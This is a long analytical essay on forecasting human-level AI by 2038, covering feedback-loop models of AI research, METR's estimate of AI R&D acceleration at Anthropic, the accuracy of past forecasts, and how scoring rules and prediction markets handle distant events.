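|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
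| *r* = 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 33.9 |

The entries in the upper row never add up to more than 110 months, however far the row continues, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite in early 2036. Something would stop the growth before then, but AI would already have changed enormously. In the lower row, efficiency grows about 110-fold by the end of 2038, when each doubling takes nearly three years.

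Nobody can measure *r* precisely enough to choose between the two rows. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a piece for Epoch AI that the debate relies on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

### Experiments and teamwork

The formula leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, software progress is proportional to

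labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour doubles while compute stays the same, progress becomes only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Dividing by 1.46 instead of 2 in the earlier formula raises the threshold for *r* from 1 to about 1.8. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, so progress slows down instead of exploding. Fixed compute slows progress less if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Companies can also buy more chips, though the limits on computing power suggest that they can't keep doing so at the present rate for long after 2030.

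The second obstacle is the difficulty of dividing work among millions of automated researchers, which Phil Trammell examines in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, adding a million researchers can't make the project more than ten times as fast. Researchers who think faster can exceed that limit, and AI agents usually work faster than people. But faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that takes three weeks to run.

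*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, breaks the feedback into separate effects and asks whether together they are strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, discuss it in a note for METR (2026). They are most uncertain about how much a more capable AI model speeds up algorithmic progress. Acceleration could stop for lack of data or computing power, or because the gains are in abilities that don't help with research. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. But they call their estimates of the economic model's parameters very loose, so the paper can't establish whether the effects are strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

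### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important evidence on the loop's current strength is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Its main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

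That interval doesn't cover every choice an analyst could make. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speedup isn't real.

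METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result.

Outsiders can check little of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, describes how METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had seen scores for unreleased models, data on algorithms and computing power, and internal surveys, and had interviewed about 15 staff. The public version relies mainly on AECI. Zvi thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished case is stronger, but METR also writes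 that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also points to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although METR thinks that progress could accelerate further.

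Anthropic had been more cautious in August. It wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

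The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic said in early November, in its filing for a share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. For a forecast of 2038, the difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but it does matter whether AI caused the speedup, because only then would the speedup reinforce itself.

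### Other explanations for the speedup

Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor a year later. If AI assistance were now doubling the pace again, we would expect some company to have sped up twice, but each has done so only once. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

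The data can also be read in more than one way. Zvi notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. That is still a large acceleration, though less than a doubling of the pace.

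Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but research compute is a separate input. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli calculates that the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Roughly, labour has 55% of the weight in the formula above, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no direct evidence of it. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reached a similar conclusion. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much AI contributed.

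Progress after 2030 depends heavily on whether research labour or compute drove the earlier gains. Better software can multiply AI labour without new factories, whereas research compute requires chips that have to be manufactured and bought.

METR's estimate also implies that AI makes Anthropic's staff astonishingly productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

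1. Overall progress comes from software and training compute together. If training compute isn't growing any faster, software has to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

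A tenfold increase in this sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes, which is worth more than a team of ten. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, notes that its findings agree with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards those polls as very weak evidence.

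Earlier estimates were far lower. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's staff had credited the first Mythos model with a fourfold increase, but Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. Participants in a METR survey (2026) said AI had doubled the value of their work by March, and they expected that factor to reach 2.5 a year later. Kwa (2026) calculated a figure above two for coding agents at Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code as before 2025. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his result.

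So either the real gain rose from around two to around ten within months, or part of the acceleration came from something else. The polls do show a rapid rise, with the 12-fold gain double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But people could be overestimating their productivity by a growing factor, and with extra research compute, a smaller gain in labour would produce the same progress.

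Naam's data from OpenAI and Google, on how long a research task agents can complete reliably, suggest a weaker feedback loop and make it harder to believe that AI will soon do research without people. They don't directly contradict METR, since people can work much faster with an assistant that often fails if they can spot its mistakes quickly.

### The AI Futures Model after November

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a three-stage model of this feedback loop. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, until a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the judgement to choose experiments worth running, and becomes the "superhuman AI researcher". In the third, automated research speeds up further progress towards AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

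The model's main input is effective compute. Forecasters can estimate its past growth from data, and the original model used METR's time horizons to help estimate how much of it automated coding would require. They have much less evidence on how quickly research taste improves, or how much progress slows when chips for experiments are scarce. Each forecaster chooses a range of values for such quantities, which is why Kokotajlo's version gives earlier dates than his colleagues' versions. Their published forecasts also account for factors the model omits.

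In November, Lifland and colleagues had to account for the 1.7-fold speedup that they inferred from METR's report, to which even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Such a speedup would put reality five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

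| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

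The methods agree closely, but they share much of their evidence, including a year of data from one company. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's trend steepened because of a new training method, several of these dates are too early. But most of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and that omission would make their dates too late.

The last row has a further problem. It keeps the few runs that match 1.7 and discards the rest, as if the speedup were certain. Suppose METR's evidence would look this strong 80% of the time if the speedup were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who had given the speedup a 4% chance should then raise that to

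(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

Someone who thinks the model was badly wrong from the start could give a much higher figure. The authors think something was wrong with it, and they compare several possible faults without reaching a firm conclusion. They wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the calculations may contain errors. Adding a second condition, that the speedup was already 1.2-fold in May, makes the model's dates later, because the speedup then grew more slowly from May to November than it typically does in the runs that reach 1.7.

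### What the loop does to a forecast for 2038

Someone who takes the loop seriously has to forecast several quite different futures at once. AI may speed up its own development until it surpasses people around 2030, in which case human-level AI will be old news by 2038. The loop may stall for lack of chips, ideas or reliable judgement. Or governments and companies may hold it back. With invented weights and probabilities, the chance of human-level AI could look like this:

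| | Weight | By end of 2030 | By end of 2038 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop runs away | 40% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| The loop stalls | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Deliberate restraint | 20% | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| Overall | | 36% | 51% | 72% |

The overall median falls in the middle of 2038, but 2038 is not a particularly likely year in any of the three rows. The forecaster gives a 36% chance to the four years up to 2030 and only 15% to the eight years after that. A plan that assumes gradual progress towards human-level AI in 2038 would therefore depend on an outcome this forecaster thinks is unlikely.

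The median is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Moving ten percentage points from "stalls" to "runs away" brings it forward to late 2033, and moving ten points the other way delays it to the middle of 2042. The probability for the end of 2038 is 59% in the first case and 43% in the second. A small disagreement about METR's report can therefore put two forecasters' medians nine years apart, so their probabilities for 2038 are more informative to compare.

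Deliberate restraint needs its own row because the AI Futures dates assume little of it. Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate during those weeks, so the call alone had not yet brought the pace back to normal.

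A short pause would make little difference to AI capabilities in 2038. If the superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay would only move it to 2029. Restraint would have to last about a decade to change the answer for 2038, and during that time cheaper chips and better algorithms would steadily let more developers build the same abilities. If Tadepalli's argument is right, limiting research compute could help, because even very capable AI researchers would be held back by how many experiments they could run. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they describe such a plan on their site *AI 2040*.

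If such an agreement held until 2038, AI's abilities that year might resemble those in a world where the loop had stalled. But the outlook after 2038 would be very different, because governments could choose to end the agreement. Many of the techniques and chips needed for rapid progress might already exist, so human-level AI could follow soon after governments lifted the limits.

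## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2038 yet. The two partial substitutes are political forecasts with horizons of up to 25 years and AI forecasts with horizons of mostly one to three years.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the longest careful test of long-range forecasts in 1988. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked for forecasts of 40 possible border changes, through war, negotiation or secession. He counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

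| Average forecast for the next 25 years | Experts | Generalists | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

These averages come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the team's reply to three commentators. It also reports how well each group told the two outcomes apart, measured as the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Over 25 years, the experts scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25, and the experts were no better than the generalists.

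Both groups beat chance in forecasting nuclear weapons and border changes, even 25 years ahead, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests this is because any country needs the same few things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. AI partly resembles both subjects, since the supply of chips follows steady trends that a specialist can learn, but nobody knows how much computing power human-level AI needs.

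Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Only 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases changed in 25 years, and AI changes much faster. The study also had only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and most participants answered all the nuclear questions in about an hour.

Luck also affects forecasters' scores. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking. Whether human-level AI exists by 2038 is also a single outcome, so it will be weak evidence about who forecast well.

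The study found one error that is easy to check for in any long-range forecast. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

Most people who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years gave lower chances for later dates than a constant risk would imply. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of an AI milestone by the end of 2030, and the same chance in each of the next two four-year periods if it hasn't happened yet. The chance by the end of 2038 is then 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. The risk may not stay constant, but a forecaster who goes only from 20% to 25% needs a reason to expect it to fall, such as slower growth in computing power after 2030.

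### Old forecasts of technology

There is no comparable record for technology. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no robot could tidy a kitchen, so whether the forecast was right depends on what "high-IQ" means. Another from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That sounds like the internet, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

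Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked the prediction found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even a forecast that can be checked may be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Most old forecasts have no probabilities attached, and being right half the time shows good calibration in someone who claimed 50% confidence but severe overconfidence in someone who claimed 90%. The forecasts can seldom be compared with a simple method, such as extending the trend, so nobody knows which were easy. Often nobody had planned to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

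Most predictions of human-level AI that have come due were too early. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, a result AI Impacts later traced to a spreadsheet error. Two of the main current forecasts fall in the same 15-to-25-year range. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 2042, which was then 18 years away, and the LEAP experts gave 2050, which was 24 years away. People have been giving dates about that far ahead for decades, whatever the state of the technology, though that doesn't make either date wrong.

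Predictions about particular abilities have been both too early and too late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. A computer did so 19 years later.

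### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. On all four AI questions, progress was faster than participants expected. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

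| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better here, but perhaps only because they expected more progress from technology in general. Their forecasts of climate technology, which progressed more slowly than both groups expected, were less accurate than the superforecasters'. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

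Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, yet it did not clearly beat the formula either. That supports projecting trends over two or three years, but it is no evidence about projecting them over twelve, because few of the trends had time to break.

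Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts can be compared with results using three sources. Epoch AI scored an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. LEAP's organisers have also published some of the panel's figures, for example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. All the forecasts in the table are group medians except the 4%, which Todd describes only as what "most expected".

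| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Expected | Result so far | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | The same | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | The same | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | The same | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
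| Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | The same | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
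| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Share of US work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | LEAP panel, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. LEAP's own data mostly support him, but several of the misses are less clear than they look.

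On FrontierMath, his figure of 40% for the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's. LEAP's question uses the original, uncorrected problems, so it may not be resolved with the 94% figure, but AI seems to have passed the experts' forecast of 75% about four years early.

Todd writes that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both are far above the forecast of 14%, and the experts had expected 33% at the end of 2030. But a commenter on the institute's article points out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between roughly 15% and 60%. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so part of GPT-5.2's apparent leap could be chance.

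Todd also says that most people expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only the public's median forecast was three hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, both slightly above METR's measurement in May, with more than seven months of 2026 left. Todd's own forecast was six hours.

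The forecast for AI use at work was wrong in a different way. The panel saw a starting level of 2% and forecast 4%, which meant that use would double. A later estimate put the starting level at 4.1%, and the rise from there to 5.7% is only about 40%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, the panel underestimated how much people already used AI and overestimated how fast its use would grow.

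An outdated starting point also explains part of the revenue miss. AI Digest's survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion. The remaining $11 billion of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

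SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the table where forecasts were too high. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty problems held scores down, which Epoch AI had doubted when it scored the survey. The audit implies a ceiling of about 84% for correct solutions, which would make a forecast of 88% nearly impossible to meet, however good the models became.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects had mixed results. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

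The people who forecast the fastest progress were comparatively accurate. Before this autumn, events had moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, and even that scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. METR's report on Anthropic then surprised even the *AI 2027* team. Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. If Dario Amodei's "few years" in January meant three, the same ratio implies that AI will surpass people at essentially everything between 2029 and 2035, although a rule based on six-month promises may not hold for longer ones.

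### How far the dates have moved

Forecasters have responded to these surprises by changing their dates. The 50% date for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024, according to Portfolio. Eight years had passed, so an unchanged date would have been 37 years away.

Metaculus forecasts show a less regular pattern. According to Hadshar, at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the site's forecasts were 2040 for the first general AI system and 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Four years later, the date for general AI was November 2030, about nine years sooner. The date for weakly general AI was September 2027, almost where it had started, after moving later between 2025 and 2026 and then earlier again. So Metaculus users mostly changed their minds about how soon general AI would follow the weaker kind.

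The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2060 as the date for an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test. In a survey just after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. Forecasts from the superforecasters on the LEAP panel now imply about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ: AGI in the earlier survey had to replace all human labour or transform the economy as much, while LEAP's definition excludes physical work. The earlier answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, just two years later. Even so, the different definitions probably don't fully explain the rise from 13% to 40%.

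The latest revisions came in November, when Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

A careful forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because somebody who expects to move their date earlier next year already has a reason to move it today. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in all three rounds since the first, which suggests that the researchers were slow to take in the evidence. But there have been only three changes, and the largest came around the release of ChatGPT. Extending the shrinking wait until the forecast date in a straight line, which would bring it to zero in 2030, would treat one large surprise as a steady trend. Forecasts on Metaculus have reversed direction, and many forecasters moved to later dates in 2025, so the next revision may not be towards an earlier date.

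### From benchmark surprises to 2038

Correcting long-range forecasts by the size of recent errors would have different effects on different questions. In the summer of 2025, the LEAP experts expected AI to take more than five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, but it took little more than one. Shortening their expected wait for AGI by the same factor would move their forecast from 2050 to 2031. The same method would not change forecasts of economic growth, because forecasters were right about GDP, and it might give a later date for the use of AI at work.

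The benchmark misses are also correlated. A model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming too, so one unexpected advance can make several forecasts wrong at once. Nearly all the missed forecasts concern tasks that a program can score, and the main argument for a late AGI date is compatible with rapid progress on such tasks. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because they disagree about how much one can infer about AGI from benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate.

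There is some contrary evidence from mathematics, where rapid progress on a benchmark did turn into discoveries. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than finding new results, and he gave only a 7% chance that it would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But this autumn's proofs came soon after models mastered FrontierMath. Mathematics is, however, the subject where a program can most easily check discoveries.

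How far a forecaster should move depends on how much more likely the surprises were in a world that is heading for AGI by 2038. Suppose they were twice as likely in that world. Someone who had given AGI by 2038 a 30% chance should then raise it to

(0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46%.

If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the answer is 34%. Anyone who has already moved their date because of the same benchmark results should not count them again.

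The record is also little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2038 to believe. Muehlhauser points out that superforecasters earned their name mostly on political questions that were settled within one to six months. Some of that skill should carry over, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and avoiding overconfidence. But expecting little change, which works well for borders and governments, leads to errors in a field that changes quickly, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters were less accurate on AI than the specialists. The tournament results also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to their views of the risks by 2100.

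Superforecasters may have learned from the experience. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. All three forecasts could again be too late. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven.

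## How can a forecast for 2038 be judged before 2038?

The question about eight-hour software tasks will probably have an answer within a year or two, soon enough for forecasters to learn from it. A forecast for the end of 2038 can't be scored for twelve years, and by then anyone who relied on it will have acted long ago. Someone who made forecasts that far ahead, and waited for each result before making another, would get three scores in a working life, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

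In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP study, gave AI a 2% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. He put the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. When the interviewer asked whether this was a hard question to forecast, he said he would have a better answer in 2030 or 2040.

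The score he expects to receive is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the 2030 question resolves to yes, Mayland's score will be

(0.40 − 1)² = 0.36,

and the median expert, at about 20%, will get 0.64.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 40% chance of being reached by the end of 2038. The table shows their expected penalty for various answers under the Brier score and under a rule that takes the difference between forecast and outcome.

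| Answer given | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If forecasts are scored by the plain difference between the probability and the outcome, someone who thinks an event is possible but less than 50% likely can expect the best score by writing 0% instead of their real estimate. A proper score, under which forecasters do best by giving their real estimate, still depends on how hard the questions were, so the public site Good Judgment Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

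None of this helps if the forecaster doesn't care about a score that arrives in 2038. At 4% interest, a $100 prize paid then is worth $62 today, and a sensible forecaster would value it at less because the organisers may no longer exist by then.

### Why markets misprice distant events

A prediction market seems to avoid the wait, because its prices move every day and a trader can sell at a profit long before the event. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 56 cents as a probability of 56%. For an event in 2038 that reading can be badly wrong. A dollar paid in twelve years is worth

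1 ÷ 1.04¹² = 62 cents

today, so a contract on an event with a 90% chance is worth about 56 cents.

Dividing the price by 0.62 doesn't recover the 90%, because the people who bet against the event have to wait for their money too. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model traders who hold their contracts to the end. If *p* is the price and *b* is the growth that money would have achieved elsewhere (here 1.04¹² = 1.60), a trader buys only if their probability for the event is above

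*p* × *b*,

and bets against it only if their probability is below

1 − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

In this model, when a contract on a 2038 event is priced at 56 cents, only people who put the event's probability above 90% would buy it, and only people who put it below 30% would bet against it. Even someone certain that the event will happen would pay no more than 62 cents, and even someone certain that it won't would not bet against it at a price below 38 cents, so all trades take place between those two prices.

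Over shorter periods the wait pulls prices towards 50 cents. If a contract costs 80 cents and *b* is 1.1, buyers need to believe the chance is above 88%, eight points over the price, while people betting against it need only believe it is below 78%, two points under. More buyers than sellers drop out, so the price falls. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably accurate close to the event, but further ahead they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Unlike in the model, real traders can sell early, but only if somebody else is willing to wait instead.

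The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the stakes. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024. Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% on certain markets, "to keep long-term pricing accurate", and Interactive Brokers was paying 3.13% in July 2026. If the interest matches what a trader could earn elsewhere, waiting costs nothing. But at 4% interest, a trader who expects 7% a year from shares still loses about 3% a year. Over twelve years, that trader would need to think an event about 70% likely before buying at 50 cents. Polymarket can also change its rate at any time, so traders can't count on 4% until 2038.

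Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, points out another drawback, which is that the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value. Someone who spends $500 on contracts that then halve in price earns interest on $250, and may still lose the full $500.

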